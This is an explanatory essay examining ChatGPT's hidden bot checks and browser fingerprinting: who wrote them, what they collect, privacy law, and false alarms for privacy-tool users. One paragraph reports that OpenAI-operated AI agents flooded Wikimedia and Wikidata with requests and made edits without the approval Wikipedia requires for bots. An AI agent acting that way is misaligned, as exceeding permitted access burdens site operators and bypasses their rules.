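One participant pointed out that paid services often have terms of use, and that buying something in a shop does not entitle customers to do whatever they like there. Another objected that a subscription already has usage limits and that anything a customer does within them is "usage rather than abuse", comparing OpenAI to cable companies that sell "unlimited" plans and then complain about customers who download a lot.

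There is good evidence that people abuse paid accounts. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese AI companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A company can price a flat-rate plan below the cost of its maximum use because most subscribers never get near the limit. Suppose a plan allows 1,000 messages a month and the average subscriber sends 200. A reseller who splits one account among several customers can use all 1,000, costing the company five times as much as the average subscriber while paying the same fee.

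This answers the objection where people share or resell accounts. It works less well for a single subscriber who automates their own account and stays within the plan's limit, since OpenAI chose that limit and could lower it. Nick also did not explain why ChatGPT runs the program with every message instead of once at login, possibly because a person can log in and then use a script to send messages.

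### The charge of hypocrisy

Much of the anger in the thread was about Nick's use of the word "scraping". OpenAI built its models partly from text scraped from the web, and readers thought it hypocritical of the company to call scraping of ChatGPT abuse. One asked whether it was fair to treat scrapers as attackers when ChatGPT's value came from people who "wrote for other people, not bots".

In the main reply, a participant called nikitaga argued that scraping static pages and scraping a free AI service are only superficially similar. Copying static pages has a "near-zero marginal cost" for the website, they wrote, but a request to a free AI service is far more expensive, so scraping it does "direct financial damage", often for the benefit of a competitor.

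Several people objected that this counts only the cost of sending a page, not the cost of writing it. A newspaper article that takes a fraction of a second to deliver may have taken a reporter weeks. They have a point, because the distillation complaints are based on the same idea, that a copier gets cheaply what the original developer spent a great deal to make.

Another participant noted that OpenAI publishes instructions for websites that want to keep out its crawlers, which are programs that visit pages one after another and copy them. Others replied that a company should ask before it copies. Opting out also applies only to future visits and doesn't remove material already in a training set.

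### What crawlers cost websites

Site operators can check the narrower claim, that scraping costs a website next to nothing, against their own bills. One participant in MyNameIsNickT's thread ran a static site, unchanged since 2016, that usually cost about $3 a month. They received a bill for more than $800 and blamed AI scrapers. Another saw thousands of requests arrive from different addresses, and found that just setting up the encrypted connections took over half of the server's processing power. But the owner of a mostly static site said that heavy scraping caused no trouble, and someone else pointed out that static pages can be hosted for free. When nikitaga asked for evidence beyond anecdotes, nobody in that exchange produced a survey.

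The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had published measurements of its bot traffic a year earlier. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. This means that bots caused roughly three and a half times as much of that traffic per page view as people did.

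The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. People tend to read the same popular articles, so these copies serve most readers cheaply. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens. Requests for those pages have to travel to a main data centre, so even a static page can be expensive to deliver to a crawler.

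Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, video and other media had also grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers, which left less room for sudden surges. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute debate video on the site. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

A comment below the article put some of the blame on Wikimedia because it had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade. Anyone who wanted the whole collection had to fetch the files one at a time. Mueller agreed that bulk downloads might help researchers and developers, but replied that bots also scraped material Wikimedia already offered in bulk.

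These figures cover all scrapers, and some participants in the Hacker News thread thought OpenAI's crawlers behaved better than most. In October 2026, however, Wikimedia published findings about AI agents operated by OpenAI, which are models that carry out tasks by choosing their own actions. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that these agents sent Wikimedia millions of requests, along with hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. Wikimedia said this traffic "may have contributed" to an outage in May, when half of all outside queries to the database timed out. The agents also made edits without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

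Wikimedia did not establish that the agents caused the outage, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is different from a crawler that collects training data. But the episode undermines the distinction between pages that take little computation to serve and answers that take a lot. The server has to work out the result of each Wikidata query rather than send a static page, much as ChatGPT has to generate each reply, though a query takes far less computation.

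nikitaga was probably right that one AI answer costs more to serve than one web page, but wrong to treat the total cost to websites as negligible. The hypocrisy charge is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but it does not make the checks unnecessary, because ChatGPT's GPUs are limited regardless of what the company did to other people's servers.

As a target of scrapers, Wikimedia has adopted a similar policy. It still lets people read for free but charges large companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Smaller sites use tools such as Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser complete a proof of work. One Hacker News reader told Nick that OpenAI's checks were "all perfectly understandable", because the reader ran Anubis to keep out OpenAI "for exactly the same reasons".

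## The case against: hidden data collection and burdens on users

A person can accept that ChatGPT needs protection from bots and still object to how it is protected. The fingerprinting program reads device traits and stores a value in the browser, and the Signal Orchestrator times the visitor's typing, both without showing anything on the screen. Because the fingerprinting program is obfuscated and can change from one message to the next, visitors can't see what it collects or notice when that changes. Readers of the list Buchodi published in March 2026 could not assume it still applied in April.

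For many critics, the secrecy matters more than any single item on the list, because people can't object to collection they don't know about. Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing the data changes people's minds. In *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024) asked 12,461 people in the United States to share their browsers' traits for research, and first showed a random half of them the values. Of those who saw the values, 65.8% agreed to share them, compared with 69.1% of the others. The difference is small, but the request was openly explained and made only once. More than 70% of the participants said they were concerned about websites fingerprinting or tracking their browsers, while only 43% felt they understood how fingerprinting works.

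Bot operators could use a published list of checks to prepare their answers. That justifies OpenAI in hiding the details, but it is a weaker reason for not disclosing the general categories of data it collects. OpenAI could tell users that it reads their graphics hardware and typing rhythm without revealing how it uses either to spot a bot.

Hidden checks are also hard for outsiders to monitor. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) recorded 30 people's browsing over ten weeks on 3,000 popular websites. Automated crawls, the usual way to count sites that use fingerprinting, missed 45% of the ones these people encountered, mainly because crawlers could not log in, get past bot detection or trigger scripts that wait for a user to act. A crawler that opens ChatGPT's page but never sends a message could miss much of what Buchodi found.

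### How identifying a fingerprint can be

Researchers use bits to measure how much a trait narrows down who someone is. If a share *p* of people have a trait, learning that someone has it gives −log₂(*p*) bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could match. A trait shared by 1 in 1,000 people gives about 10 bits, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits.

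The bits from several traits can be added together only if the traits are independent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people have a certain graphics chip and 1 in 1,000 have a certain screen size, so that each trait gives 10 bits. If the traits were independent, one person in a million would have both, and together they would give 20 bits. But if the chip is sold mainly in one laptop, perhaps half the people who have it also have that screen. Then 1 in 2,000 people have both, and the screen size adds only one bit, for a total of 11.

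The traits in real fingerprints overlap in the information they provide. Berke and colleagues analysed 13 traits from the 8,400 people who agreed to share them. Several are also on Buchodi's list, including screen size, memory and the name of the graphics chip. Each trait's entropy, the average information it provides, ranged from about 0.5 bits to 6.8 bits for the detailed name of the graphics chip. Measured together, the 13 traits gave 12.1 bits. Adding up their separate entropies gives 33.5 bits, which would seem enough to pick out anyone on Earth, but this counts the overlapping information more than once.

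Part of that gap comes from the sample size. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that a sample of *N* fingerprints can give at most log₂(*N*) bits, reached when all of them are different. For 8,400 people the limit is 13.0 bits, so the true figure for a whole country could be well above 12.1.

About 60% of these fingerprints were unique within the sample, but they might not be unique among all ChatGPT users. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) compares a 2010 study, in which 83.6% of fingerprints were unique, with a later one in which only 33.6% were. The 2010 volunteers mostly heard about the study through technology sites and social media, while the later study collected over two million fingerprints from visitors to a French news site. *SoK* (2025), a review of web-tracking research, says it is unclear whether uniqueness results apply to other groups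 of people or to real browsing.

A fingerprint that matches many people worldwide may match far fewer once the visitor's city is known, and Buchodi's list includes the city. In a city of 100,000 people, everyone shares a time zone, so that trait's 2.1 bits don't help distinguish them, but the other 12 traits in Berke and colleagues' data still provide about 10 bits. On average, that would narrow 100,000 people to roughly 95. This estimate assumes that devices in the city vary as much as those in the national sample, and it is probably too high because the sample is limited in size.

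OpenAI receives the visitor's IP address even without the fingerprint, and *SoK* reports that an address, alone or with a few other signals, can identify users. The fingerprint therefore helps most with identification when the address is less informative, such as when the visitor uses a VPN. Critics find this especially objectionable because people who use a VPN have often chosen to be harder to recognise.

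### What a 2026 study found

*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how quickly ordinary browser traits distinguish people from one another. Volunteers ran a test page in their browsers, and the study analysed 1,095 records after removing repeat submissions. It focused on WebGPU, a newer way for web pages to use the graphics chip, but also recorded more familiar traits and added them to the analysis in groups.

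| Traits included so far | Total bits | Bits added | Unique records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and operating system | 2.96 | – | 0% |
| + their versions | 4.28 | 1.32 | 3% |
| + screen, time zone and hardware | 9.66 | 5.38 | 72% |
| + test drawing (canvas) | 9.75 | 0.09 | 77% |
| + fonts | 9.83 | 0.08 | 83% |
| + WebGL details | 9.95 | 0.12 | 90% |
| + WebGL drawing and basic WebGPU details | 9.96 | 0.01 | 90% |
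| + active WebGPU tests | 10.10 | 0.14 | 100% |

Browser, operating system, screen, time zone and hardware were together enough to make 72% of the records unique. Further traits seem to add little because a sample of this size can show at most 10.1 bits, and there was little left to add. The active WebGPU tests would have added 7.1 bits to the browser and operating system alone. In a larger population, fonts and graphics would probably separate many people whose other traits match.

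Berke and colleagues also found that older users were more likely to have unique fingerprints, and that people with lower incomes were easier to single out than people with higher ones. They could partly infer a user's age, gender, income level and race from the traits in a fingerprint. Neither study measured typing rhythm, so their figures do not show how much the Signal Orchestrator's records could add to the risk.

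### Why the stored value matters

Following someone over time requires a fingerprint that stays the same, and many do not. In Santos-Grueiro's study, 80 browsers completed the test more than once. The conventional fingerprint stayed identical in 62 of them, but the combination of conventional traits and WebGPU results did so in only 45. Browser updates, a new monitor or a different time zone can change a fingerprint, although tracking software can sometimes match the new fingerprint to the old one.

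A value saved in the browser avoids this problem because it stays the same until someone deletes it. Santos-Grueiro used a random identifier in local storage to tell which browsers had returned. A site with both a stored value and a fingerprint could recognise a browser by the stored value after an update, and by the fingerprint after the user clears the stored data.

Buchodi found that ChatGPT's page has the elements needed for this, but did not show that OpenAI combines them. Penligent also found no evidence that OpenAI or Cloudflare uses the signals for advertising profiles. Critics object that users have to rely on the companies' assurances about how the signals are used.

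### People who look like bots

Critics also object that the checks stop or delay people. Many of the complaints on Hacker News came from users who had tried to protect their privacy. One Firefox user described "drowning in captchas". Another had cancelled a ChatGPT subscription almost two years earlier because the site kept setting puzzles. A third asked Nick whether users would always have to choose between privacy and functionality, and said people now needed at least two browsers, one to satisfy the checks and another to avoid tracking.

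Not everyone shared these experiences. One reader replied that ChatGPT worked in Firefox with a VPN and the browser's strongest fingerprinting protection turned on, though some other sites would block that setup. Several ordinary Firefox users said they rarely or never saw puzzles. All of these accounts are anecdotal, and many concern Cloudflare's checks in general rather than ChatGPT's.

The complaints have a good technical explanation. *How bot detection misfires on non-mainstream browsers and privacy tools*, from Castle, a company that sells bot detection, explains that ad blockers can stop the checking scripts from running and that anti-fingerprinting tools create inconsistencies that look like forgery. VPN users share addresses with bots. Bot-detection systems can then mistake signs of privacy protection for automation.

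A trait can be much more common among bots and still be a poor reason to block someone. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 visits come from people and 50 from bots. If 2% of the people and 40% of the bots hide their graphics details, that trait is 20 times as common among bots, but blocking every visit that has it would stop 19 visits from people and 20 from bots.

Cloudflare tells some users openly that their privacy settings are the problem. In hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026), the developer of a small browser reported on 30 May that Turnstile had been looping endlessly for about a week. Cloudflare's test page reported false WebGL information. On that page, Cloudflare warned that privacy tools "make your browser look like a bot trying to hide its identity" and suggested temporarily allowing fingerprinting.

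The developer's conclusion that tracking was the only possible purpose goes too far, since a mismatch in graphics details can reveal a bot. Hiding those details also doesn't always lead to a block. In *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, a Hacker News thread about the post, a commenter replying to HypnoticOcelot reported passing Turnstile in Firefox with WebGL switched off and a VPN on, and also in Tor Browser, which is built for anonymity. This commenter has the same username as the person who reported no trouble with ChatGPT in March, so the two reports probably come from the same person. Another participant found that the same Firefox protection broke Turnstile on an Android phone. In a Privacy Guides forum thread with the same title, a user reported that Mullvad Browser passed with all its protections on.

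Tor Browser and Mullvad Browser are each designed to make all their users look alike, which may help explain these results. A checker can learn to accept a combination of traits that many users share, while a small browser with its own unusual combination stands out.

Cloudflare has acknowledged some of these problems. TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* lists Pale Moon, Falkon, SeaMonkey and an older long-support version of Firefox among the affected browsers. In April 2026, a user wrote in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, on Pale Moon's forum, that several sites were working again but Cloudflare's own troubleshooting page still looped.

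### How often the checks fail people

The best measurement of Turnstile failures comes from Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, an undated technical guide. It reports that 98.7% of completed Turnstile challenges succeed in normal browsing with standard privacy settings, which leaves 1.3% that fail. Firefox users complete a challenge on about 2.1% of page loads, so one fails on roughly one page load in 3,700.

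The average failure rate of 1.3% suggests that failures are rare for typical Firefox users, but it doesn't show whether the complaints are justified. The data does not separate people from bots, and one person stuck in a loop may produce many failures. The same average could mean that everyone fails about one challenge in 77, or that most people never fail while a small group fails almost every time. The reports of endless loops suggest the second pattern.

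Mozilla also collects the results by privacy setting, but lists as an open question whether failure rates differ between standard and strict protection. That comparison would be more relevant to the complaints than the overall average. The figures cover challenges that Firefox can recognise on a page, whereas the program Buchodi decoded runs invisibly. They are a rough guide to Turnstile in general, but provide little evidence about ChatGPT's checks.

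There is even less evidence about disabled users. Friendly Captcha's *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility* claims that false alarms trap people in repeated checks and particularly affect those with non-standard setups. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product and gives no measured rate. The claim is plausible because someone who dictates a message or uses a special input device may produce none of the usual typing patterns, but it is unknown whether ChatGPT allows for this.

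Cloudflare has tried to make the visible parts of its checks easier to use. *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, describes an audit that found tiny text, vague error messages and red warnings that made people feel they had failed. The company redesigned these screens after testing with eight people in eight countries, and aimed for the strictest level of the international web accessibility standard. A sample of eight can reveal confusing wording but is far too small to measure how often a check wrongly rejects someone. Cloudflare planned to track how many challenges people complete and how many they abandon, but the article gives neither figure.

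### One company as gatekeeper

One reader asked Nick what the public gives up when large technology companies make one corporation the gatekeeper for "vast swaths of the Internet". Bacevicius and colleagues report that Cloudflare serves Turnstile and its full-page challenges 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. At that scale, one change to a detection rule can lock a browser out of many unrelated websites at once.

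Small browser makers may then need Cloudflare's cooperation to keep their products usable. Cloudflare (2025) announced a Browser Developer Program to work with them and acknowledged that its checks were becoming more complicated. A participant in the HypnoticOcelot thread said that joining required signing a confidentiality agreement, and that the maintainer of Cromite, a privacy-focused Android browser that often has trouble with Turnstile, had refused to sign.

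Google runs bot checks too. In Mozilla's data, an older version of its reCAPTCHA appears on 8.5% of page loads, and Cloudflare's Turnstile appears on 5.2%. But users complete Turnstile about 20 times as often, partly because many reCAPTCHA boxes are at the bottom of forms that nobody fills in.

Cloudflare points out that each website chooses whether to use Turnstile and can replace it. But visitors can't choose which bot check a site uses, so ChatGPT users who object to Turnstile would have to switch to another chatbot.

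### Privacy terms and phone numbers

Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum*, updated in June 2025, replies most directly to fears of tracking. It states that the company collects Turnstile's signals "solely to detect and block bots", not to identify, profile or target anyone. Cloudflare also says it cannot "directly" identify people from these signals. That may well be true, but the qualifier matters because a company can recognise a browser by its combination of traits without knowing the user's name.

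Under the terms, Cloudflare is a processor when it protects a customer's website, handling the data on the customer's instructions. It may also use the same signals to improve Turnstile, and for that purpose it is a controller, which means it decides for itself why and how to use them. Improving bot detection goes beyond checking one visitor to one site, though it is a much narrower purpose than advertising.

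Regulators and customers can hold Cloudflare to its public promise, but the promise limits only Cloudflare. OpenAI's terms govern OpenAI's own use of the results, and the addendum may not cover the fingerprinting program if OpenAI wrote that program.

Another reply is that the alternatives could be more intrusive. In its early days, ChatGPT required phone verification. A phone number belongs to one subscriber at a time, often for years, and the phone company may know that person's legal name. Collecting 12 bits of browser traits is much less intrusive than that.

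But people know when they give out a phone number, and they can refuse. The comparison also works best for visitors who have not logged in. Logged-in users have already given OpenAI their account details, so OpenAI collects the fingerprint in addition to those details.

### When a site may read device data without consent

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, known for its effect on cookie banners. It requires consent, based on clear and comprehensive information, before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent* notes that the rule applies to more than cookies.

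A value saved in local storage fits the description easily. Reading traits such as memory or screen size fits less obviously, but the EU's data protection regulators interpret the rule broadly. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, adopted Guidelines 2/2023 on the subject in October 2024, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Scope of ePrivacy Directive* (2024). The guidelines build on an earlier opinion about device fingerprinting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)*. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) criticises the draft's very wide reading of "storage", "information" and "access", which the final version barely changed. Typing rhythm remains a harder case because the browser produces it during the visit.

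Even if the rule applies, a site does not need consent when the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. ConsentStack, a company that sells consent banners, puts Cloudflare's Turnstile in this category but warns that its classification is "not a legal ruling". *Is Cloudflare Turnstile GDPR compliant?*, published by Turnstile's competitor captcha.eu, is more cautious, saying that sites do not always need consent but must justify their use of personal data under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Meeting the GDPR's conditions does not remove the separate requirement in Article 5(3).

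Cloudflare calls its signals strictly necessary for detecting bots, but the legal test is whether they are strictly necessary for the service, here a conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it can't keep a free service running without effective checks. Critics could reply that a less intrusive check, such as proof of work, would be enough. The earlier cost estimate suggests that a computation light enough for ordinary users would barely affect a reseller, so OpenAI has a reasonable answer for some browser checks. A stored value is harder to justify as necessary if the program could repeat its checks with each message.

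A French decision shows that a bot check can breach privacy rules even when it is used for security. In March 2023, the data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000 for several breaches, including using Google's reCAPTCHA without telling users or obtaining their consent. reCAPTCHA collected hardware and software details and sent them to Google for analysis. Cloudflare's use of signals to improve Turnstile raises a similar issue, although Cloudflare's stated purpose is limited to bot detection.

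Lawmakers elsewhere have been more accommodating. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists preventing or detecting fraud in connection with a requested service as an example of what can be strictly necessary. Creating fake accounts fits that description better than automating a few free questions while logged out. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included an exception for maintaining or restoring the security of a requested service, but Commission proposals take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a law.

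The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5(3), so people who object to web tracking often rely on wiretap laws. Plaintiffs often use California's Invasion of Privacy Act because it allows damages of $5,000 per violation. They typically argue that a website let another company record their activity without permission.

In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected such a claim, brought under Pennsylvania law, in *Popa v. Microsoft*. Microsoft's software had recorded how a visitor used a pet-supply website, but the court found that the visitor had not shown the kind of concrete harm needed to sue in federal court. A similar lawsuit over ChatGPT's typing and pointer records could face the same obstacle. A claim based on secret recording by an outsider would also depend on whether any company other than OpenAI receives those records.

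## The case that the analysis claimed too much

Sceptics mostly accept that the hidden programs exist and that Buchodi decoded them. They object to the post's title, *ChatGPT Won't Let You Type Until Cloudflare Reads Your React State*, which claims that the check locks the text box, that it reads React state, and that Cloudflare does the reading. The published evidence does not show a locked text box. It shows a check for application state but no reading of conversations, and it leaves open whether Cloudflare or OpenAI wrote the program.

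### Does the check stop people from typing?

One early reader asked MyNameIsNickT whether the title's claim about typing was true or whether ChatGPT only held back sending a message. Nick did not answer in the thread. Another participant, electroly, noted that Buchodi makes the typing claim only in the title. The post shows that the React application starts and that the browser then makes a request connected with the check, but Buchodi does not report trying to type while that request was pending. Penligent also considers the title stronger than the evidence and says instead that the check appears to hold back protected actions.

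*Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* repeats Buchodi's claim in its title, but its first sentence says only that the program has run before the user presses Enter to send a message. That could be true even if the user had been typing freely the whole time.

Some users did have trouble typing. One recalled that ChatGPT used to keep everything they typed while the page was loading. Another had often seen the page erase their first words once it finished loading, though OpenAI seemed to have fixed this. A third was sure the check was the reason the text box didn't respond at first.

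The way the page loads could explain all of this without any bot check. Brotzky (2026) found in *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web*, published by performance.dev, that the server first sends a static placeholder that looks exactly like the text box. The real editor replaces it once the editor's code arrives. On a slow connection, a visitor may click on the placeholder and get no response.

Other users blamed the check for slow typing in long conversations. Brotzky found that ChatGPT keeps every message in the page, including those scrolled out of view, so the browser has more to handle as the conversation grows. This better explains a slowdown that gets worse with length, since Buchodi reported nothing to suggest that the check takes longer in a long conversation.

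Brotzky's study also contains evidence against a lock on the text box. A first visit loads more than a hundred JavaScript files, but the page marks only 14 of them for early loading, and a setting postpones other start-up code until the text box works. Sentinel's requests run in the background while the visitor types, so that they cause no delay after the visitor presses Enter. OpenAI would have little reason to get the text box working so early and then lock it. But Brotzky examined the site about three months after Buchodi's post, and OpenAI may have changed the sequence by then.

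The typing claim also fits poorly with Buchodi's other findings. Buchodi says the application state appears only after React has taken over the page, and by then the text box would normally work. The server sends a new program for every message, so a lock that lasted until each check finished would return after every answer. One user behind a corporate firewall described a long wait between an answer and being able to reply, but they also mentioned network delays and slow computers, which could fully explain the wait.

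### Why a site might hold back typing

Mike Hearn, who says he developed the first version of Google's equivalent system, gave a reason for blocking input until the detection script has loaded. If people can type before the script is ready, some will send a message without any typing data, so missing data is only weak evidence that a visitor is a bot. If the site blocks early typing, ordinary users will nearly always supply the data, and its absence becomes suspicious.

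Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits, 500 of them from bots, and 200 of the bots send no typing data. If 190 people also send none because they type too early, bots account for 51% of the visits with missing data. If the site blocks early typing and 10 people still send no data, the bots' share rises to 95%.

Several participants replied that the site could let people type and delay only the sending. Under MyNameIsNickT's comment, vlovich123 pointed out that the check would usually finish before the user finished typing, so most people would never notice it. They added that OpenAI's measurements of delay could miss the harm done by blocking typing, because the company can't observe how quickly someone would have sent a message otherwise.

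Hearn answered that JavaScript has to observe the typing, and another participant added that how a person types is part of the signal. But electroly distinguished between waiting for the recording script to start and waiting for a server to reply. Once the script is running, it can record the typing while the request is in progress.

Hearn then said he had not looked at the exact sequence in ChatGPT, and offered another reason. Once a site has sent a user's action for checking, the user must not be able to change it, or the site could receive a different version from the one that was checked. vlovich123 objected that this doesn't apply to users who have not yet been able to submit anything.

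Hearn's first argument is a good reason to wait for the recording script, which ChatGPT has in the Signal Orchestrator, but not to keep the text box locked until a server replies. Hearn was also describing how a site might sensibly work, and did not claim to have seen ChatGPT work that way.

Timed recordings of the page on fast and slow connections would settle the matter if they showed when the text box first accepts typing and when the reply to the check arrives. Buchodi's title is right if the box always waits for the reply, but if people can type sooner, the check at most delays sending a message.

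### What "React state" means here

The title is much broader than the three entries on Buchodi's list. In React, "state" can mean almost anything an application keeps in memory while it runs, including a half-written message, so a reader could easily take the title to mean that Cloudflare reads people's conversations.

The client bootstrap is mostly settings. Brotzky found nearly 400 kilobytes of it in the page, covering the visitor's login status, language and region, and which features and experiments were switched on. It included 556 feature switches on the day Brotzky looked.

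On ChatGPT, loader data includes instructions for what the browser should fetch in advance, such as the list of available models or the user's conversation history, so the history itself probably arrives separately. The application can access loader data through the router context, which is React Router's record of the open screen.

None of these objects normally needs to contain the message a user is writing. Loader data is the least certain case. A page showing an old conversation might load some of it as loader data, but the program may only check that the data exists.

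Penligent has low confidence in the claim that the evidence proves Cloudflare reads prompts. Supporting that claim would require showing that the program reads a field containing message text, and none of the 46 entries Buchodi names is such a field. The nine unexplained properties leave a small chance that one of them is, but that would have been the biggest finding in the post, and Buchodi is unlikely to have left it out.

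One person who replied to Nick was more worried about what such code could do, because a script running in a page can inspect the page's contents. That is generally true of any outside script that a website loads into its page. Brotzky reports that Sentinel starts inside a sandboxed frame, a part of the page that the browser can keep separate from the rest. But a completely isolated frame could not read the router context, so if Buchodi's list is correct, either some of the code runs in the main page or the main page passes the data to the frame.

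Both companies also handle users' messages without the fingerprinting program. OpenAI receives every message in order to answer it. Cloudflare's network carries the traffic, and it must handle a request in readable form to add a city to it. The privacy issue is better described as collecting details about users' computers than as reading their conversations. When one reader remarked that OpenAI already sees their prompts, another replied that the objection was to collecting details about their computer, which they would not otherwise have sent.

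Buchodi could publish the decoded programs with the participants' personal details removed. Readers could then check whether any instruction reads message text, and whether the results include the contents of the loader data or only confirm that the data exists.

### Does the check prove that the app has started?

Like Hakan's archived pages, Brotzky's study also gives reason to doubt that the three entries prove start-up has finished. In July, ChatGPT's server wrote the client bootstrap into the page's HTML and sent the loader data alongside it. If it did the same in March, both could have reached the browser before React took over.

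Readers also found a problem with one of Buchodi's examples. Buchodi wrote that a headless browser would lack these entries if it loaded the HTML without running the site's JavaScript. One commenter objected that headless browsers do run JavaScript. Another replied that people sometimes turn it off when scraping, to save time and resources. A third pointed out that a browser with JavaScript turned off could not run the fingerprinting program either. It would therefore fail the check whether or not the program looked for application state.

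Buchodi's other example, an imitation browser that runs only the bot check, is stronger. The check is useful against that kind of bot, even if it doesn't prove everything Buchodi says it does.

### Who wrote the program?

Buchodi attributes the program to Cloudflare, and there are good reasons to suspect the company is involved. The program arrives in a field with "Turnstile" in its name. According to Penligent's account of the post, four of the five edge data labels begin with "cf". Cloudflare also runs its own checks on ChatGPT, and Brotzky saw the company's challenge requests start as soon as the page loaded.

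Yet the program does not behave like ordinary Turnstile. One person in the thread under Nick's comment noted that Turnstile works on sites without React and, as far as they knew, had no site-specific checks. They also said the token with Sentinel in its name was not a Cloudflare cookie.

Cloudflare's documentation supports these doubts. The tests that Cloudflare describes could run on almost any web page. Cloudflare's troubleshooting guide allows sites to use Turnstile without Cloudflare's network, and on those sites the program would find no edge data. Ordinary Turnstile would not need a ChatGPT-specific entry such as the client bootstrap.

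Cloudflare may have built a special version of Turnstile for OpenAI. One participant presumed that OpenAI's enterprise plan included one. When another doubted that Cloudflare could check for the right application state without help from the site's developers, someone replied that a customer paying tens of millions of dollars might well get to contribute. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it.

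The edge data is weaker evidence that the programs came from Cloudflare than it seems, because OpenAI keeps this data too. In *ChatGPT keeps a Bot score on you!*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user shared part of their ChatGPT logs. The logs listed the user's city, country and continent under Cloudflare's labels, next to details whose labels began with "oai", presumably for OpenAI. A program that uses a city supplied by Cloudflare could therefore have come from either company.

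The same record contained a Cloudflare bot score of 89, which alarmed the user. Another user explained that the scale runs from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), so 89 was a good result. OpenAI can therefore receive Cloudflare's assessment of a visitor as a number, separately from anything the fingerprinting program collects.

The labels may even be evidence that OpenAI wrote the program. The user's logs contain Cloudflare's label for the city, "cf-ipcity", whereas Buchodi found "cfIpCity", which is written in a style that programmers often use for names in JavaScript. The IP address label on Buchodi's list also matches the one Hakan found in the HTML of shared ChatGPT conversations. Whoever wrote the program apparently knew the names that ChatGPT's page uses.

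The program's delivery route also suggests that OpenAI is involved. Penligent says the program arrives in the reply to a "prepare" request, and Brotzky found a Sentinel request with that name going to ChatGPT's own address. Brotzky describes Sentinel as OpenAI's system, separate from Cloudflare's challenge, but still attributes the decoded program to Cloudflare. OpenAI's server could be passing on a program that Cloudflare wrote, so the route alone does not identify the author.

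The returned token is perhaps the best clue that OpenAI's own server examines the collected values. Cloudflare validates ordinary Turnstile tokens, but according to Buchodi, ChatGPT's token carries those values in a form that anyone with access to the traffic can decode.

OpenAI is therefore more likely to have written the program, or at least the parts specific to ChatGPT, though it could still be a customised Cloudflare product. Neither company is known to have said who wrote it. Nick wrote only that "we apply protections", which would be true whichever company wrote it.

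A comparison with other websites could provide stronger evidence, though a clear statement from Cloudflare or OpenAI would be simpler. If unrelated sites that use Turnstile receive programs in the same unusual format, the underlying system probably comes from Cloudflare, but if only ChatGPT uses that format, OpenAI becomes a much stronger candidate.

### Can OpenAI read the results?

Buchodi says that the disguise keeps OpenAI from reading the collected values, but also that whoever generates the program can read them. If OpenAI generates the program, the first statement is wrong.

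Even if Cloudflare generates the program, it is doubtful that the disguise would stop OpenAI from reading the program or the token. Both pass through ChatGPT's server, so OpenAI has access to the same traffic that Buchodi, an outside researcher, decoded without help from either company. OpenAI's engineers could presumably do the same, though Cloudflare might ask OpenAI by contract not to look.

Hearn described a stronger design, Google's, which computes a constantly changing key from the browser's environment instead of writing the key into the program. Someone who wanted to hide the values from OpenAI would have had good reason to choose something closer to it. The disguise on ChatGPT's program seems better suited to slowing down bot operators and curious outsiders.

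Users should therefore assume that OpenAI can read the fingerprint and could connect it to their account when they are logged in. The analysis does not show whether OpenAI does so. Evidence about that would have to come from OpenAI's servers, for example through an independent audit or a detailed response to a user's request for their data.

### Complaints about style and novelty

Many readers objected to the writing itself. In the discussion that MyNameIsNickT joined, several commenters called the post AI-generated, and one said they flag such articles as spam. Another counted eleven headings in about 1,000 words and found the post choppy. Those who called it AI-generated were judging by style, which is weak evidence of how someone wrote a text. Buchodi is not known to have commented on the claim.

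Others found the result unsurprising. One had assumed that all sophisticated bot detectors check whether a site's JavaScript has run. Another skimmed the post for a "punchline" and concluded only that OpenAI wants people to use its real application. But someone else replied that most anti-bot services do not collect extra data for individual customers. Nobody in the thread named another site with a comparable check, so finding out how unusual ChatGPT's is would require a survey of large websites.

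One defender of the post asked its critics whether everybody already knew how ChatGPT uses Turnstile, and whether the post contained any factual mistakes. The critic who answered named no mistakes but complained that Buchodi had presented an ordinary bot check as a sneaky secret. A third person agreed with both, finding the technical details interesting but the suggestion of a consumer scandal unsupported.

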